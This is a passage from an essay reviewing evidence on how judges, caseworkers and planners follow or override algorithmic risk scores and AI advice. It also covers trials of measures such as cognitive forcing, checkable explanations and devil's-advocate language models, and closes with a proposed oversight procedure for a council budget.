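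Across all eligible defendants, however, the incarceration rate and the average sentence stayed the same. Low scorers got shorter sentences and high scorers got longer ones, although the tool never recommended being harsher on anyone. Judges had apparently treated a missing tick as advice to be harsher. A cabinet could likewise treat a missing mark as advice against a proposal if its AI adviser marked only some proposals as sound.

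Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving high-risk people into custody and low-risk people out of it reduced crime, although it should have. Part of the reason is that judges were more lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their risk scores. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in adult custody added only nine. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert a defendant under 23 than an older one with the same score and recommended sentence.

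Courts have long gone easier on young offenders because they consider them less culpable, so these departures were probably not mistakes about risk. In a simulation where judges always followed the score, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, compared with four in reality. Judges were using their discretion to serve an aim that the score left out, which is one of the main reasons for giving it to them.

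Other departures are harder to defend. Judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white defendants with similar high scores and recommended sentences. In the half of courts that responded most to the tick, sentences for black defendants also rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white defendants. Judges also do not seem to have been correcting the tool's errors. Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score from the files, and it did not help predict when judges would depart from the official one.

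The tool's influence faded over time. Judges diverted 45 to 50 per cent of low-risk defendants in its early years and 35 to 40 per cent in later years. The gap in sentences at the cutoff was widest in the first two years and afterwards mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Bainbridge's account of automation might lead one to expect the opposite, with judges deferring to the tool more over time. One judge told researchers that using the tool was like going to a psychic. Judges may have tried it and not found it useful, or the training may have worn off.

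Prosecutors and defence lawyers effectively made some of these decisions. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and in many of them the two sides had already agreed on a sentence for the judge to approve. The records don't show whether the judge or the prosecutor ignored the tick.

### Whether overrides improve on the algorithm

A criminal sentence has several purposes, so it is hard to call a judge's departure from a risk score wrong. Bail decisions are easier to evaluate. In one large mid-Atlantic city, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before the case ends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges there improved on the algorithm when they overrode it.

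Judges often overrode the algorithm's recommendations. NBER's research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that between October 2016 and March 2020 they rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain one.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge might reject a recommendation only because she is more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's threshold, which is not an error. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge has chosen worse if more of her 80 miss court or are arrested again than the algorithm's 80.

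She detained some of the people on the algorithm's list, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges. Without that estimate, the data would be consistent with any share of judges doing worse than the algorithm, from none to 98 per cent.

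Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides that were no better than random, while 10 per cent beat the algorithm. The journal version of the paper gives the same 90 and 10 per cent figures.

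The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often for defendants with similar scores and records, so a court could not have told them apart by monitoring override rates.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also overreacted after hearing about a defendant whom police had arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by about 12 percentage points at most. The stronger judges showed no such reaction. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race.

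The judges who improved on the algorithm did not differ from the others in age, politics or years on the bench, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Only about six of the study's 62 judges were in this stronger group, so this is tentative evidence about what skilled judges have in common. The results do suggest that any single rule for all judges would have drawbacks. Removing all discretion would lose the improvements those six or so judges make, while leaving everyone's discretion in place would keep the errors of the other 56.

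Angelova and colleagues cite similarly mixed research on other professions. Managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm's advice ended up with worse employees. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know when the guidelines do not fit.

### Following advice for protection

Kentucky bail judges already had risk scores when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. Because the method of calculating the scores did not change, Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, was able to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of knowing the risk.

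Decisions without money bail became about 50 per cent more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk ones. Part of this increase may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the policy required them to look. After accounting for this possibility, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common in cases near the cutoff.

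Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points among people who faced only a minor charge and had no convictions, no missed court dates and no pending cases. Any judge could see that these people were low-risk, so she can have learned very little from the score.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, she can point out that the official form advised release. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit if judges took the recommendation as an instruction from the state. In either case, the judge follows the advice for a different reason from the minister in Aghion and Tirole's model, who defers because the adviser knows more.

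Stevenson and Doleac suspect something similar in Virginia, which had a separate tool for sex offenders. The tool could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, by 50 to 300 per cent, yet sentences for rape fell by roughly 24 per cent after its introduction. In interviews, several judges suggested that this happened because a low score gave them something to cite if the public objected to a lenient sentence.

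Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing a competitive election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Laboratory research suggests that people who must account for their decisions check advice more carefully. But these judges had to account to voters for one kind of mistake, releasing someone who should have been detained, and they seem to have followed the advice that protected them from it.

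### Agreement and deference

The median Kentucky judge overruled the new recommendation about two thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). Judges could overrule it that often and still be influenced by it. Suppose that, in cases where leniency was recommended, judges had been lenient in 22 of every 100 before the policy and in 33 of every 100 afterwards. They would be overruling the recommendation two thirds of the time, but it would still have made leniency 50% more common.

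Virginia's figures can mislead in the other direction. Judges agreed with 44 per cent of the recommendations to divert, which might look like substantial deference. Yet near the cutoff the tick kept only about six defendants in every 100 out of custody. Judges would probably have diverted most of the others anyway. (The comparison is rough, since a shorter jail term could also count as diversion and the tick may have mattered more or less for people far from the cutoff.)

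Since agreement is not necessarily deference, finding the net influence of advice on a yes-or-no decision takes a second group of similar cases in which officials never saw it:

net influence = agreement when officials see the advice − agreement when they do not

An agency that records only how often officials agree with recommendations cannot tell how much the advice changed their decisions. If officials agree with 70 per cent of the recommendations they see, and would have made the recommended decision in 65 per cent of those cases without the advice, it has shifted a net 5 per cent of decisions. If the second figure is 30 per cent, the advice has shifted a net 40 per cent. Nobody can make this comparison for a single case, so nobody could verify that the judge in *Loomis* would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

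### The Dane County trial and a reassuring review

In a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues arranged for judges to receive the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, in some randomly chosen cases and not in others. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes it as the first randomised field trial of its kind. When judges saw the recommendation, they followed it 70 per cent of the time, but the rates at which they wrongly released or wrongly restricted defendants did not differ significantly from the rates in cases where they did not receive the score.

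The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. If half the cases were in each group and about 30 per cent of defendants went on to commit misconduct, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to four percentage points. A gap like the 2.4 points in Angelova and colleagues' city would usually have gone undetected. The scores could also have improved some decisions and made others worse.

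Wisconsin judges may have had better reason to depart from the advice than mid-Atlantic judges did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations called for cash bail in too many cases where the defendant would not have reoffended, and so did worse than the decisions judges made unaided.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this trial and the observational studies that AI advice has had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They see no evidence of over-reliance and think the decline in Virginia should calm fears of automation bias. They acknowledge that they did not search the literature systematically and that most of the good studies cover a few American tools.

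The evidence supports the claim of modest effects on average, but less well for individuals. Virginia's overall diversion rate fell from 34 to 33 per cent, according to Stevenson and Doleac, and Dane County's error rates barely changed. But a defendant who narrowly missed Virginia's cutoff got a sentence 23 per cent longer. In a study that the review does not cite, the Kentucky recommendation changed bail for many people near the threshold.

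Even some of the averages in the review are larger than its wording suggests. It describes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies as finding "small reductions" in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. That ratio would lower an incarceration rate of 50 per cent to 39 per cent. Caution is still warranted, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

The claim about over-reliance is harder to test with these records. Frequent overrides show that judges do not approve everything, and most of the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city look like under-reliance. But a judge who often rejects good advice may still accept bad advice. To detect over-reliance, researchers would have to examine the recommendations that judges followed and count how many the judge had enough information to recognise as wrong. None of these studies reports such a count.

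The tools are also very different from an AI system that drafts a page of reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk instruments in use are old statistical checklists, often with only a few inputs. Judges who disregard a checklist result might respond differently to a well-argued paragraph about the defendant.

### Caseworkers in Pennsylvania and Poland

Judges are used to disagreeing with recommendations because prosecutors and defence lawyers make them constantly. Caseworkers have less independence, and the evidence on whether they keep control ranges from encouraging to very discouraging.

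In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether reports of child abuse or neglect should be investigated. A tool gives them a risk score based on county records. For a time, a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. This gave researchers a set of known errors in the advice, which real agencies almost never provide. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

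Staff in this working agency were more likely to override the tool when its score was wrong. That goes against most of the evidence, which in Green's reading suggests that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. The staff could have done this without noticing the fault. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, and people who give weight to such evidence will tend to depart from a score most often when it is furthest from the facts. The evidence would have helped them less if the county's records had been wrong, because they would have relied on the same mistaken records that the tool used.

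From 2014, a computer in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on a questionnaire, and the profile determined what help they could get. People in the third profile could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. It attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

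A departure rate under 1 per cent gives strong reason to suspect that the clerks deferred, but it does not prove it, because nobody knows what profiles they would have chosen themselves. A clerk could also influence the profile earlier, through how she asked the questions or entered the answers, and the records would then show only that she agreed with it. The reported reasons are better evidence of deference, because lack of time and fear of a supervisor can lead people to accept a profile whether or not they agree with it.

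### Choosing whom officials examine

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials examined families themselves, but a risk model had chosen many of those families. The tax authority used the model to score applications and sent those with the highest risk scores to staff. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reported that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

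Suppose there are two groups of 500 families, and both make errors in 5 per cent of their applications. The model sends officials 400 files from one group and 100 from the other. If the officials check every file perfectly, they will find 20 errors in the first group and five in the second. The officials have made every decision themselves and every finding is correct, but the first group has been caught four times as often for the same conduct. If the authority then treats those findings as evidence of which group is riskier, the model's next selection may be even more lopsided.

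An override rate would not capture this, as with other omissions, because nobody can override the model when it leaves a family off the list. The officials had failed the agenda test before they opened a file. They would have needed a random sample of other applications to find out what the model missed and whether it had singled people out unfairly.

The model caused only part of the harm. The authority also demanded that parents repay whole years of benefit over small errors or missing paperwork, under a harsh reading of the law that the courts upheld for years. Selecting files more fairly would have spread this treatment more evenly but left it just as severe. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, ruining many of them financially, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021.

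### Adjusting a forecast

Businesses have recorded far more cases of people departing from advice than courts have, and they soon learn whether each departure helped. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. In each company, software forecast demand for a product, and a planner could then change the forecast.

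In three of the four companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often did harm. A plausible reason is that planners make large changes when they have information the software lacks. If the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units and a planner knows that a supermarket is planning a promotion, she might raise the forecast to 1,250. If sales then reach 1,300, she has cut the error from 300 units to 50. If she has no such information and raises the forecast to 1,030 because 1,000 feels a little low, she is as likely to add error as to reduce it.

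Upward changes were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and they more often went in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues interpret this as optimism, since most people in a company would like to sell more.

This is the closest field evidence to a council's budget forecasts. If a new wage agreement will raise the cost of home care and the AI system has not taken it into account, the treasurer should change the forecast substantially. She should be more reluctant to cut 1 per cent from a figure just because it looks high. Optimism in councils means hoping for low costs rather than high sales, so downward adjustments probably deserve more suspicion.

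Planners who use demand forecasts are unusually well placed to learn when to depart from advice, because they see the outcome whichever figure they chose. By contrast, a bail judge who detains someone never learns how that person would have behaved if released.

### Why officials differ

The share of advice that officials reject varies enormously from place to place.

| Setting | Advice | Share rejected |
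| --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky bail | Do not set money bail | About 67% (median judge) |
| Virginia sentencing | Divert from jail or prison | 56% |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Detain | 54% |
| Mid-Atlantic bail | Release | 12% |
| Dane County bail | Follow the recommended conditions | 30% |
| Polish job centres | Assign this profile | Under 1% |

Workload is part of the explanation, but it does not always lead to deference. Bail hearings usually last only minutes, yet bail judges reject a great deal of advice, perhaps because they have shortcuts of their own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which a two-factor rule best explained the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants, although judges say they weigh many factors. When time is short, an experienced judge can use her usual rule, while a clerk who has no rule of her own, or no confidence in it, is more likely to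 accept the computer's answer.

The effort required to depart from a recommendation also matters. Virginia's judges received two kinds of recommendation on the same cover sheet. They had to give written reasons to sentence outside the guideline range, and about 80 per cent of sentences complied with the guidelines. They needed no reasons to ignore a ticked box recommending diversion and impose the usual sentence, and they did so more often than not. The two are not strictly comparable, because a range is easier to comply with than a yes-or-no recommendation, but the difference is consistent with paperwork discouraging departures. In Allegheny County, staff rejected wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so officials may accept a moderate amount of extra work when they have good evidence and expect the supervisor to listen to it.

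Officials who have other information can weigh it against the advice. The hotline staff had the call itself, while the Dutch officials did not know why they were looking at a particular family. But the mid-Atlantic judges all had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them made worse decisions because they used it. The Polish clerks had met the people they were profiling, and it made almost no difference to what they did. Extra information seems to help only when officials can tell which parts matter and are free to act on them.

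The judges facing election showed that local incentives can make the same advice more or less attractive from one month to the next. Virginia's legislature reappoints judges every eight years, and since 2009 it has formally considered how well they comply with the guidelines. Resources matter too. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges divert more low-risk defendants where the county offers an alternative such as mental health treatment. Where it offers none, a judge who agrees with the score may still reject the recommendation because there is nowhere to send the defendant.

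Albright also cites the US immigration enforcement agency, whose release rate halved after its risk tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's underlying predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation. But if officers had been relying on the recommendation to protect them from blame, they would have had good reason to stop releasing people once it was gone, whatever they thought of the risk.

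## Trials of ways to keep human judgment active

An institution whose staff accept too much bad advice could make them think about a case before they see the advice, change how the advice is explained, reward accuracy, or bring in a second adviser to disagree. Researchers have tested all four, mostly in short experiments with members of the public. They have done much less testing of measures that an office would have to build into its staffing and records.

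### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing adds a step before a person can accept the easy answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists as examples checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and requiring a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. In some conditions the suggestion appeared at once, while in the three forcing conditions people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.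 The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion after a forcing step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people would still have done much better on those meals without the AI. But people also rejected more of the AI's good suggestions, and overall accuracy showed almost no difference. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72 to 67 per cent.

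The three steps did not differ significantly, so the trial gives no reason to think that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. An institution might still prefer answering first because it leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. That record becomes less useful if people's first answers drift towards the system's, as they did in the experiment with dots.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But the average rating for wanting to use the system frequently was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

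Forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues divided participants by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Both groups got better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy such thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent, while the others had no significant gain, going from 3 to 6 per cent. If a council made its members write down figures before opening the draft, the members who benefit most might therefore be those who would have checked anyway.

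Results with language models are less encouraging. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study that tried to protect people from a model's false claims by making them read, highlight or formulate something themselves. The paper lists this study among evidence that forcing people to engage can make automation bias worse. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors. People soon start clicking through a prompt that appears on every case.

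### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people catch errors. About 100 people in each condition judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone with an AI saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

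Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people got 89 per cent right with the confidence figure alone and 88 per cent with an explanation as well. Explanations for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when it was wrong.

Of these tasks, the logic questions most resemble a budget draft with a paragraph of reasons under every line. One of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for each possible answer, all in the same tone and of the same length, so readers could not spot a wrong answer by the quality of the prose.

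In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that people ignore explanations when checking them takes as much effort as doing the task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. For some participants it also highlighted the route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

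On small and medium mazes, the highlighting did not detectably reduce over-reliance. On the largest mazes it did, and an exploratory analysis found that it also raised accuracy. A 50 × 50 maze is slow to solve unaided, but it is easy to see where a coloured line crosses a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right, up") did not help on the medium mazes, because readers had to trace each step on the maze themselves. Over-reliance fell further when the researchers made the wall crossings more obvious.

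The two sets of results are compatible because people could check the coloured line against the walls, whereas the written arguments for the logic questions gave them something to believe. A budget has no similar feature to check an explanation against, so a paragraph that justifies spending €11 million on home care could be consistent and still be based on last year's wages.

Sources that people can check may help keep their judgment active. Lumbroso and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) both describe an experiment on language models in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Checkable sources helped them accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. A council would get more from a link beside each forecast to the invoices and the wage agreement than from a longer explanation, but only if somebody opens the link.

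### Displayed uncertainty

A system can also show how sure it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance or made people deliberate more. In the study with meals, however, a confidence figure on the doubtful suggestions did no better than the explanation alone. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw confidence figures did better than both the AI and unaided people on all three tasks. But every group that saw recommendations also saw a figure, so the figures may not be the reason.

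A confidence figure is useful only if it is lower when the advice is wrong. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's raw confidence figures because they did not match how often the model was right. A general disclaimer cannot meet this requirement because it is the same on every answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* lists a randomised trial that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail.

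### Accountability and training

Telling people that they will have to answer for their decisions has had mixed effects. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried it with airline pilots in simulated flights and found no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the experimenters had told them, checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

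The result was more positive in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Participants with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters held them accountable. In the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance.

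Holding people accountable slows their decisions and may change something other than their accuracy. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, participants who expected to justify their strategy in a task shared with an AI partner decided more slowly and did worse individually. They also gave more resources to the AI, which did better. The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. The bail judges, for example, followed more advice to detain just before an election. An institution that wants accuracy should review a sample of approvals as well as rejections, and ask about both kinds of mistake.

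*Computer Says No* (2021) proposes, but does not test, a less formal kind of accountability, in which the people who use a system's recommendations have direct contact with the people affected. A councillor who will visit a home-care centre next week, for example, may read its budget line more carefully.

Training can include practice cases with advice the trainer knows is wrong. In the maze experiments, participants who saw small and medium mazes had ten practice rounds, two of them with wrong suggestions. They learned right after each answer whether it was correct, but they still over-relied on the AI afterwards. Since everyone got this practice, the experiments do not show whether it helped. Skitka's training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than lessons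 about bias did.

### An adviser that argues the other side

A second AI system could argue against the first one's recommendation or against whatever the group seems about to agree on. Bansal and colleagues tried a simple version, showing people the case for the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI was unsure. People became less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

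Groups may have more to gain, since their members often know different things. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and the best candidate was clear only if the group combined these facts. In two thirds of the groups, a language model followed the discussion, summarised what people had said, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to come too quickly. It did not know the facts about the candidates.

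With the model, 52 of 92 groups (56.5 per cent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6 per cent) without it. This is a large gain from a system that gave no recommendation and left the choice to the group. But the trial did not test the three functions separately, so the devil's advocate may have contributed little. The model also made groups more likely to be unanimous, and only unanimous groups could count as right. Better sharing of information probably explains part of the gain, because groups in which everyone saw the model's messages revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without the model.

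People with less power in a group find it harder to disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put one junior member with three seniors in each of 24 groups. When a language model raised its own counter-arguments, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved. In another version, the junior member could privately send objections to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors took part more in this version but felt less safe and less satisfied. These measures of experience do not show whether either version led to better decisions.

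In an earlier study of such a devil's advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior was glad to find that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another thought the extra effort was pointless if the outcome stayed the same.

### Measures for a whole institution

A software designer can add a waiting step, but an institution has to decide how many files each person gets and who may change the adviser's instructions. The table gives the closest evidence for six such measures, the last two of which are only proposals.

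| Measure | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on caseload | Experiments on workload and time pressure, with mixed results |
| Written reasons for following as well as departing | Virginia's judges, who had to justify only some departures |
| Planted errors | The fault in Allegheny County that displayed wrong scores |
| Periods without the AI | Dane County's trial, which withheld scores in order to evaluate them |
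| Independent control of data and instructions | None from trials |
| Published override records | None from trials |

A caseload limit gives people time to check the AI's recommendations. *Computer Says No* cites research suggesting that a lighter mental load reduces automation bias, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. A limit can be expensive. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one reviewer can do 42 in a seven-hour day, so an office that receives 200 recommendations a day needs five. People may also not use the time they have. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had 82 seconds per application and used far less.

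Many offices ask for reasons only when someone departs from the advice, which makes agreement the easier choice. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer AI errors when correcting them took extra effort. Requiring reasons for both choices would make agreeing take as much effort as disagreeing. But two minutes of writing on each of 200 cases would take almost seven hours, and staff in a hurry would probably ask the AI to write the reasons. It would be more practical to require reasons for a random sample of cases.

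Lumbroso proposes that each recorded decision include the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the confidence level and a "falsifier", meaning a condition under which the decision would have been different. For example, an auditor can check "we would have cut this line if enrolment had fallen below 900", whereas "the forecast seemed reasonable" names no such condition. He illustrates the format with his own software projects and has not shown that it improves decisions.

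Planted errors would directly measure whether people notice bad advice. A manager adds deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue, counts how many the reviewer catches, and withdraws any the reviewer misses before they affect anyone. Planting errors would also make checking feel less futile. If her manager added four planted errors to every 100 recommendations, the benefits officer who had to check for more than nine hours to find an error would find one in less than two hours.

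The manager would need many planted errors to judge an individual reviewer. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could have a true detection rate from about 39 to 78 per cent. For a reviewer who catches 60 of 100, the range is about 50 to 69 per cent. Judging the whole office's procedure by the results would be fairer than disciplining one person, and staff should know in advance that the tests exist.

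Periods without the AI could help preserve skills and would show what staff decide unaided. If officials get 85 per cent of cases right with the AI and 70 per cent without it, working without it one day in ten would lower their overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. An office could avoid harming anyone by using closed cases, though staff might take those less seriously.

Independent control of the adviser would stop the people who want a particular decision from choosing what information it uses. A council could require its auditor to approve the list of sources and the system's instructions, and to test the system again after each update. Under the Australian guidance, *Accountability*, agencies should consider what review and acceptance testing a system needs when its use changes. Warning users about a slant is probably a poor substitute for independent control, as the experiment with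 mock mayors suggested.

Published records would let outsiders see whether advice changes decisions. Publishing the override rate alone could do harm if it became a target, since staff could meet it by rejecting sound advice. It would be more useful to publish how often the advice turned out to be right, separately for cases where officials followed it and cases where they didn't.

### A procedure for a council budget

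The hypothetical council with €40 million to divide could combine several of these measures, though nobody has tested the combination. The council would apply the full procedure only to budget lines above €1 million and a few smaller ones that the clerk picks at random.

1. **Set the question.** Before anyone runs the AI, members write down what they want to decide and which options they will consider, including a higher local tax and borrowing for a bridge. This addresses the loss of the agenda, which a draft that only divides €40 million among four departments would take from them.

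2. **Fix the sources and instructions.** The auditor approves them and publishes any later change. This makes it harder for the finance office, or a vendor's update, to steer the budget unseen.

3. **Practise on last year's draft.** The accounts have since shown which forecasts were wrong, so members can see what kinds of mistake the system makes. This addresses misplaced trust, as well as distrust of forecasts that the system usually gets right.

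4. **Estimate first.** Each large line gets one named member, who writes down a figure before opening the draft. The member for home care writes €12 million, because the department has overrun three years in a row. This step counters automation bias, and naming one person stops everyone from leaving the work to someone else.

5. **Open the draft and check the gap.** The AI forecasts €11 million and links to the payroll. The member finds that €8.5 million of this is wages at last year's rates, and that a new agreement raises them by 6 per cent. That adds €510,000, so the line should be €11.51 million. Her check has corrected a commission error in the making, and it has also corrected her own estimate.

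6. **Look for what is missing.** An officer who has not seen the draft lists urgent problems from inspection reports and complaints. The list includes a bridge that the AI never mentioned. This is the only step that reliably looks for omission errors.

7. **Hear the other side.** A second system, with its own instructions, argues against the draft's cut to road repairs and retrieves the minutes from the year when the council had to reverse one. Members who already favour a cut have to answer the argument, which makes selective adherence harder.

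8. **Vote and record.** Members debate the extra €510,000 and decide whether to take it from parks or raise the tax. They vote by name, and no line takes effect by default. The minutes give reasons where the council followed the draft as well as where it departed from it, and state what would have changed each decision. This addresses the rubber stamp and gives next year's auditor something to compare with the accounts.

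### The objection that friction wastes good advice

Any step that makes people hesitate over bad advice may also make them hesitate over good advice, a problem Vasconcelos and colleagues raise with cognitive forcing. In the trial with meals, forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five.

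If an adviser is wrong in five cases out of 100, forcing would prevent about one wrong decision and cause almost five. That would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This may be true of decisions to take a child into care or close a hospital, but not of most routine payments.

One reply is that friction can be selective. The council slows down only over large lines and forecasts that differ from a member's own figure. Another reply is that some safeguards make checking easier instead of making acceptance harder. In the large mazes, the highlighted routes reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy, without requiring people to give up good advice.

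A third reply is that an update may make the adviser less accurate, and people who do what *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls "merely complying with the system" would have no protection. It may be reasonable to give up some accuracy so that people notice such a decline, although an office could often notice it more easily by checking a random sample.

The exact balance between errors prevented and good advice rejected is uncertain in real offices because most participants in these trials had little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that fitted their own work, while five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. If professionals over-rely less, forcing will prevent fewer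 errors and may be harder to justify when it also leads people to reject good advice.

If a system is wrong once in 100 routine, reversible cases, making officials deliberate over every recommendation would probably waste their time and might make their decisions worse. They would do better to approve most recommendations quickly, check a random sample properly, and spend the time saved on cases where a mistake would be hard to undo.
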